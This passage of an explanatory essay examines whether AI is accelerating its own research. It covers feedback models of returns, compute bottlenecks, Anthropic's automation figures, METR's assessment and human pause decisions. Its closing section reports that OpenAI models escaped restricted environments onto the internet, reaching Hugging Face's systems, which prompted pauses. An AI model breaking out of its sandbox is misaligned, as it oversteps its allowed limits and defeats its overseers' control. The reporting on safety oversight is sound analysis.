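| 0.8 | C | 0.8 | 4 months | about 81 months |
| 1.2 | half of C | 1.2 | 9 months | about 53 months |

Taken literally, the equation for the accelerating case gives infinite quality after 31 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite sum, as they did in Solomonoff's argument about speed. Quality cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then.

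The returns, λ/β, determine whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are again 1.2, but ten doublings take 30 months instead of 23. A forecaster therefore can't date a takeoff from the returns alone.

In the last row of the table, C is halved from the start and everything else stays the same, so every doubling takes 2.3 times as long. In a company, investors, executives and managers decide the value of C. A story that goes straight from "AI can do the research" to "AI improves ever faster" depends on an assumed value for C but leaves out the people who agreed to it.

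Halving C leaves λ/β unchanged, so the acceleration continues. It delays the point at which quality becomes infinite, which is impossible in reality, from month 31 to month 71. The extra 40 months might not reassure people who think an explosion would be a catastrophe, unless they can use the time.

### Estimating the returns

No laboratory has yet handed all its research to AI, so economists estimate the returns to research using data from periods when people did the work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, relies mainly on data from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field. Epoch compared how fast programs became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, its central estimate of the returns was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, the central estimates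 ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Forethought then adjusted these figures upward. Epoch had measured only efficiency, but researchers also give software new abilities and find better ways to use a finished model, and each might raise the returns by up to a factor of two. Forethought's best guess after the adjustments was about 1 to 4. The adjustments are informed guesses, and they matter a great deal because several of the unadjusted estimates are close to 1.

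A second adjustment lowers the estimate instead. Computers got much faster while those researchers were working, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from having more chips to experiment on. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, Forethought reduced its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

This range includes both outcomes. Suppose software quality is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, as in Forethought's illustration. With returns of 2, the next ten doublings take a little over three months. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten of them take 85 years. Forethought concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" if people do not prevent it, and that nobody can be confident either way. The claim about uncertainty has much better support than the estimate of likelihood.

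Progress could be fast at first even if it later slowed. With returns of 0.7 and the same starting speed, software would become about 30 times better in slightly under a year, which Forethought compares to the current yearly progress from software, chips and spending combined. Even without an explosion, people would have to cope with a year of rapid change in systems that could already do AI research.

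### When chips run short

The equation assumes that research depends only on the number of researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and at leading companies these experiments take up most of the research budget for chips. Epoch estimated that in 2024 about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of models and most of the rest went into experiments.

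A million brilliant researchers with one computer between them would spend most of their time waiting. The severity of this problem depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research, however many researchers there are, if the elasticity is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

Suppose researchers and chips are equally important at the start, and a laboratory then multiplies its researchers by a million without buying any chips. In the standard formula, its research effort less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2.

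In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether the real elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above or below 1. They show that an explosion requires AI labor to be able to stand in for computing power, and AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how AI companies' use of researchers and chips changed with the relative price of the two, and got two very different answers. In a later paper with seven other economists, they call these findings inconclusive.

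People inside the laboratories have impressions but no measurements that would settle the matter. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the program might go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute." If that is right, and the same relationship holds when computing power is cut, halving it would slow research to about 60 percent of its former speed. This is one person's guess about a team of human researchers, but it suggests that computing power matters a lot even before anyone automates the work.

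Forethought gives several reasons why a chip shortage might slow an explosion without stopping it. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early, and learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

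These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test each idea on a model nearly as large as the newest one, and the newest models keep getting larger, the larger experiments will use up the savings. Nobody knows to what extent ideas need testing at that scale.

Training takes time as well as chips, and a large model may need months of it before it can help build the next one. Forethought suggests spending part of each gain in efficiency on speed. A laboratory that can train models 30 times as efficiently could make the next model ten times as large and still finish in a third of the time. As long as each round of training can be shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion more than it would prevent one.

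Finally, the models usually assume that research no longer needs people. Whitfill says his analysis starts from an AI that "perfectly substitutes for AI researchers". If even a small part of the work still needs people, that part can limit the speed of the whole. If people do one tenth of the work and the rest takes no time, research goes only ten times as fast.

### Fifteen percent per point

In practice people and AI systems now do research together, and the simple equation does not cover that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the group that includes Whitfill and Wu, divide the feedback into three steps:

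1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable.
3. More capable AI systems add to research effort.

The strength of each step is the percentage change in its result for each one-percent change in its cause. If the three strengths multiplied together come to more than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress speeds up even if nobody adds staff or computing power. A laboratory whose progress speeds up while it is also buying chips has not shown that its acceleration is self-sustaining.

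Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. That puts the returns to research at about 1, the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down.

The second step uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

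The third step is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers have estimated that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 48 percent to research effort. It would need to add 100 percent for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, so they conclude that this is not yet happening.

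The conclusion is sensitive to the first step. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold each year, counting all stages of building a model. If research effort still only triples, the returns rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the observed 9 percent. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, because laboratories have begun to use much more computing power for automated coding. Another estimate they list is that algorithms for the first stage of training improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, which raises the threshold to about 18 percent.

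The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. Newer models probably add more per point than older ones did, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest model could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is below it. Two of the nine economists work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

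One experiment suggests that spending more on today's AI agents soon adds little to research progress. Cunningham and other METR researchers paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples from the low branches. A better model would be like a taller robot, which could reach higher branches, so the experiment is better evidence about buying extra hours from an existing model than about building a better one.

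### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may reach human level. He questions whether growth could be as fast and last as long as the takeoff story needs.

He points out that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for a takeoff. Something that grows by 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times as large, and something that doubles every two years still needs twenty. People who tell takeoff stories therefore often assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

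Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that the growth is physically possible, or that nobody has ruled it out, is not enough. Past rapid growth is weak evidence because rapid growth often ends. World population grew so fast for part of the twentieth century that a 1960 paper extrapolated it to infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

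He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. His most relevant example is computer chips, whose capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with vastly more people and money.

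The feedback equation already includes this fall, as β. For a takeoff, better software must bring in enough new research effort to outweigh it, and the chip example supports that possibility. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. That gives returns of about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Forethought's estimates for computer hardware are 5 and 7, which it thinks may be somewhat too high. Chip progress did not become explosive because better chips didn't supply the researchers for the next ones, so people had to hire them. AI that does AI research would change this condition, since better software would itself add research effort.

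The answer does not settle Thorstad's point about duration, because returns above 1 today may not stay above 1 while software improves a thousandfold. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above human ability, since people are just the first animals clever enough to do science. Thorstad could reply that ignorance of the limit is no evidence that it is far away, and neither side has much evidence about where it is.

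People also differ on how extraordinary the claim is. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that progress in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. People with a strong forecasting record gave 8 percent. Even that acceleration would fall well short of an explosion.

Later critics have looked for diminishing returns in AI itself. In the autumn of 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas showed that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

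In both versions of the worked example, each doubling takes more research than the last, so that increase alone doesn't show whether progress will speed up or slow down. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes about 1.7 times as much research as the last, and slows down when it takes about 2.3 times as much. The dividing line is 2, so a critic of the takeoff claim has to show that the multiple is higher than 2, and a defender that it is lower.

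*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a weaker version of the argument. El Louadi notes that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a popular test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores on that test can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached that limit. He also observes that people control the money and chips behind AI progress, which is more useful because it applies whatever the returns on spending turn out to be.

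### Who sets the numbers

The worked example keeps λ and β constant for ten doublings, but they are likely to change. The returns must eventually fall to zero, when the software is as good as the hardware allows.

They could fall much sooner if AI is good at only some parts of the research. If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, then making that process free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt," in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever the AI can't improve. They also expect the first acceleration to favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most of the work that people pay for. This would satisfy the equation without producing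 the takeoff that the stories describe.

The numbers also depend on what researchers choose to look for. Studies of past algorithms have found that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. If this is inherent to algorithms, better ideas will soon stop helping a laboratory that cannot buy more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed supply, they or their AI systems might find different methods. We therefore can't use the history of a period when companies were constantly expanding to determine the returns in a period when they are not.

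C is the number that most obviously depends on human decisions, and it has rarely been constant. Suppose λ is 0.8, so that software progress would slow down by itself, but people double C every year. Software quality then ends up doubling four times a year and continues at that pace. This might look much like a takeoff to an outside observer, but it would last only as long as somebody paid for the chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the laboratories' budgets come largely from investors who expect future gains rather than from current revenue. C therefore depends partly on how many investors believe a takeoff story.

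Forethought, which takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously, writes that the actions leading up to one "would all be human choices." It describes how people might hold progress at a constant rate, the narrow case between speeding up and slowing down. They could add barriers when AI improved alarmingly fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Forethought also proposes that companies agree in advance not to exceed some pace, perhaps five times the recent one, without specific safeguards. A single company that did this would slow only its own research, so its rivals would have to agree as well.

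None of the equations predicts whether people will do any of this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI *could* do from research that it does, since a company may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. The decision to automate is one of the things they still want to add to their model. They also mention that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, but the condition for acceleration doesn't include this political limit on C.

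Researchers could get better evidence on the technical numbers. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. A laboratory could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra chips to others, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

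Forecasters could also treat the human decisions as inputs. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers, points out that a 20 percent chance of some event gives officials little idea whether their own actions would change it. It recommends forecasts that depend on particular choices about investment or diplomacy, and independent tests of the takeoff models that already influence investors. With the feedback equation, an official can halve the number of chips, or add a two-year delay before a company automates its research, and see how much the result changes under each estimate of the returns.

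## What laboratories measure when AI does AI research

Filling in the feedback equation requires figures from inside the AI laboratories, which began to publish some in 2026. These figures help to test whether machines already drive their own improvement, as Altman's remark that we are in the singularity implies. That test involves three separate questions: how much of the work AI does, how much it speeds up research, and who chooses the goals. For example, a spreadsheet does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic and makes her many times faster, but it does not determine which companies she audits.

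### Who writes the code

The best-known figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. As of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's share of AI-written code is unusually high. The company put it at between 70 and 90 percent in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive had given a figure of about 30 percent in April 2025. A study in *Science* examined Python functions that American programmers had uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub and found that AI had written about 29 percent of them.

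AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers probably don't type more than they used to, because that remainder includes code from automatic tools and some of Claude's work that Anthropic failed to attribute. But AI's share could have risen from almost nothing to 80 percent mainly because the total amount of code grew.

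Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save the company four years of anyone's time.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers all of its AI research and development. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's automation scale at which people still supervise the work. The label doesn't indicate who chose the task. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be too high if the models overestimated their part in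 it.

Forecasters have already extrapolated the index. thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the February and August values reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an exponential curve through the same values reaches it before the end of 2026.

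### Eight times, fifty-two times or 18 percent

A company whose models write most of its code might improve its products no faster than before if writing code was never the bottleneck. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) calculated how much a researcher's total output would rise with eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard economic formula multiplies their total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If only half of it is worth having, total output only doubles. Anthropic also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

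Laboratories also ask their researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt interprets the figure, taken literally, to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. He thought so large a gain very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

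By October, employees who used the company's most capable unreleased model put their gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast thanks to AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

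Experiments have given much smaller numbers. METR (2026) timed programmers on open-source software tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, they took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later round, returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, though METR could not rule out that AI had made no difference to either group. The true gain may be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones that AI helps most.

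Anthropic also runs its own test on every new model, giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

| What went faster or grew | By how much | Basis |
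|---|---|---|
| A small training program | About 52 times | Anthropic's fixed test, April 2026 |
| Output per employee, with the best unreleased model | About 12 times | Employees' own estimates, October 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Anthropic's records, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| Output per researcher | About 4 times | Poll of 130 employees, March 2026 |
| Open-source programming tasks | 18 percent less time | METR's experiment, returning programmers |

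These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. The training program has a fixed goal, an automatic score and a lot of waste in the starting code, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. A takeoff depends on how fast the company's models improve, which none of the figures measures.

### Two years of progress in one

Staff from METR, an outside organization, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

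The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

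The estimate depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models had been too low, or because the company tunes its models to the tests less than others do.

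The measured speed-up also depends on the starting point. The opening of METR's text, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes a warning that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If it was a quarter slower than normal for the company, the speed-up over the normal rate would be about 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR also warns that its index relies on tasks with checkable answers, which may make progress look faster than it is. However, growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

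Someone looking only at the models on sale could not have found this acceleration, and could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models.

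Anthropic had been giving lower figures. Its public Risk Report of August 2026 said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

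In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with that model, found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. According to thezvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's figures can be reconciled with this. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

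Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the findings as showing that it already has. In its separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's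 early warning threshold.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

Progress in AI can speed up because human researchers have a good idea, so a faster pace alone does not show that AI caused it. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which human researchers designed to work through a problem at length before answering.

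METR calls its figure of 80 percent a guess, and has published two grounds for it. First, METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start to grow faster, which removes the most obvious rival explanation. Second, its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR also thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's part had grown since then.

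None of this yields the number 80. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so readers outside the two organizations cannot check them. METR's staff submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the staff had found most informative.

One economic objection doesn't depend on the missing pages. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, bases it on R&D compute, the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A laboratory whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

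Karthik Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as effective and the laboratory has the same number of chips for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the laboratory also quadruples those chips, progress speeds up fourfold. Someone who overlooked the added chips would credit AI with the entire gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the added computing power is included.

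A defender of METR could answer that the company assigned the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, so the gain from the chips is indirectly due to AI. Counting the gain this way may be better for predicting the next year. But managers still have to assign the chips and investors have to pay for them, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that restrict R&D compute. Such rules would have less effect if AI alone caused the acceleration.

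Cotra approaches the question from the other end and asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have sped up by more than a factor of 2. She estimates 2.5 to 3, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
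2. Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers got faster, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the gain in labor may have to be about 10 times.

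The factor of 2.5 to 3 follows if algorithms accounted for between half and two thirds of earlier progress. If they accounted for half, for example, that half must triple for the total to double.

Her answer is, to her surprise, close to the 12-fold figure that employees reported. But her argument assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't also be evidence that it did. If some of the gain came from extra chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the second step requires much less of the researchers. The 12-fold figure also rests on polls that METR considered very weak, so the agreement might be a coincidence.

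Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation of the feedback between AI and research leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in ideas, chips or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Whether the acceleration will reinforce itself depends on the returns to research. One year of faster progress at one company, during which people also changed other things, is not enough to determine those returns.

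### Who chooses the problem

The laboratories say that people still choose the goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern," a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities." The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

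Anthropic gives a similar account in *When AI builds itself*. The company says that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains much worse than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing. It offers two pieces of evidence that this gap is closing.

In one AI safety project, Claude agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was zero if the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing. They proposed, designed and ran all the experiments themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly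 to full-sized models.

The other is a test of judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

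The models' 64 percent win rate is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from comparisons with people's known mistakes. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that the models won only about 20 percent of the time when the same test was run on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. Following the model would help when the researcher was about to make a mistake but hurt when the researcher was about to choose well, and nobody knows during the session which is the case.

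Anthropic argues that Claude lets each researcher direct far more work than before, even if it never learns to choose problems. Great ideas in AI are years apart, the company says, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument that research will go faster, but people still lead the research it describes. Anthropic has found that their time becomes the constraint, since engineers now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes. An automated reviewer helps, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

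Independent evidence on open-ended research is thin, but so far less favorable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the results match what Anthropic reports about its own staff, that AI carries out research much better than it judges what is worth finding.

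Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's newer models have made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks, even though scores elsewhere kept rising. This suggests that progress on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to progress on less well-specified ones. It doesn't refute METR, which studied a different company and limited its main estimate to well-specified tasks. METR is itself unsure how far that estimate applies to less well-specified work.

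Riemer and Peter, who dispute that AI has begun to improve itself, argue that people still start every training run. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, they are right, and this matters because whoever starts a run can also decline to. But a person can start a run while contributing very little to it. If a model had designed the run, chosen the data and predicted the result, the person who approved it would be in charge only in the way a foundation is in charge of the research it funds. METR's findings are better evidence that people still lead, because they concern the content of the work. The researchers it interviewed said that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they described "signs of life."

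### What would count as machine-led research

An employee who estimates that AI makes her 12 times as productive is comparing her work with what she would have done in the same month and job without AI. She may know how long a task took, but she has to guess how long it would have taken otherwise, or whether she would have attempted it at all. Asking more employees does not help, because they all have to guess too.

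The figures that don't rely on memory have a different weakness, because the company chooses what to count and publish. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the June figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want to appear to be accelerating. But Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, so not all of its errors would please investors. A company that has promised extra precautions above a certain speed also has a reason to report a lower speed.

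METR's assessment addresses part of this problem, because METR took no payment for it and formed its own conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that an exact account of the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic could address it by letting a second outside group examine the same evidence in confidence. McCandlish also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

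Better access would show more reliably how much AI speeds up research, but finding out whether AI can lead research would require letting it direct some. A laboratory could give two groups the same number of chips for six months. In one group, people would choose the questions and use AI as much as they liked. In the other, AI systems would choose the questions, divide up the chips and decide when to abandon an approach, and people would step in only for safety. Outside judges would compare the improvements without knowing which group had made them. If the second group did at least as well, and did so again with the next model, it would be fair to call the research machine-led.

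Anthropic's safety project comes closest to this, but it falls short because people chose the problem and decided what would count as a solution. A laboratory could also use its ordinary records for a simpler measure, by counting how often researchers reject the directions a model proposes and checking whether the work suffers when they accept them. As long as the rejections improve the results, people are contributing something the machines lack. If the rejections stopped making a difference, people would still control the chips and the power supply but would no longer be leading the research.

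## Cases in which people decided the pace

People who control the chips can switch them off. OpenAI did so twice in the late summer of 2026, and during the second pause it gave up a finished model it had planned to sell.

Determinists can reply that holding back only delays the same outcome a little or moves it elsewhere. A case is evidence against them if holding back led people to build something different, or if the delay was long enough to matter. The evidence is stronger if holding back was expensive. Of seven decisions from 2026 that affected the pace of AI development, or were meant to, some increased it.

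| Decision | Who decided | Under what pressure | For how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a promise to pause, February | Anthropic | Competitors who might not pause | No end date | A pause now depends on having a significant lead |
| Pausing part of training, August | OpenAI | A security incident, and a model with dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
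| Pausing the most capable models, September | OpenAI | Another security incident | 11 days | Training without internet access |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Poor results in safety tests | 50 days until the next version | The public never got the model |
| Calling for a slower pace, September | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Fast progress and the July incident | No end date | Promises to admit outside evaluators |
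| White House accord, September | President Trump and six companies | Executives urging caution, a president opposed to brakes | Voluntary | Promises of auditors and internal controls |
| Capital spending plans for 2026 | Four technology companies | Competition in AI | One year | 77 percent more spending than the year before |

### Two pauses and a shelved model

Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models got out of restricted environments and onto the internet. In July, the models got as far as the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

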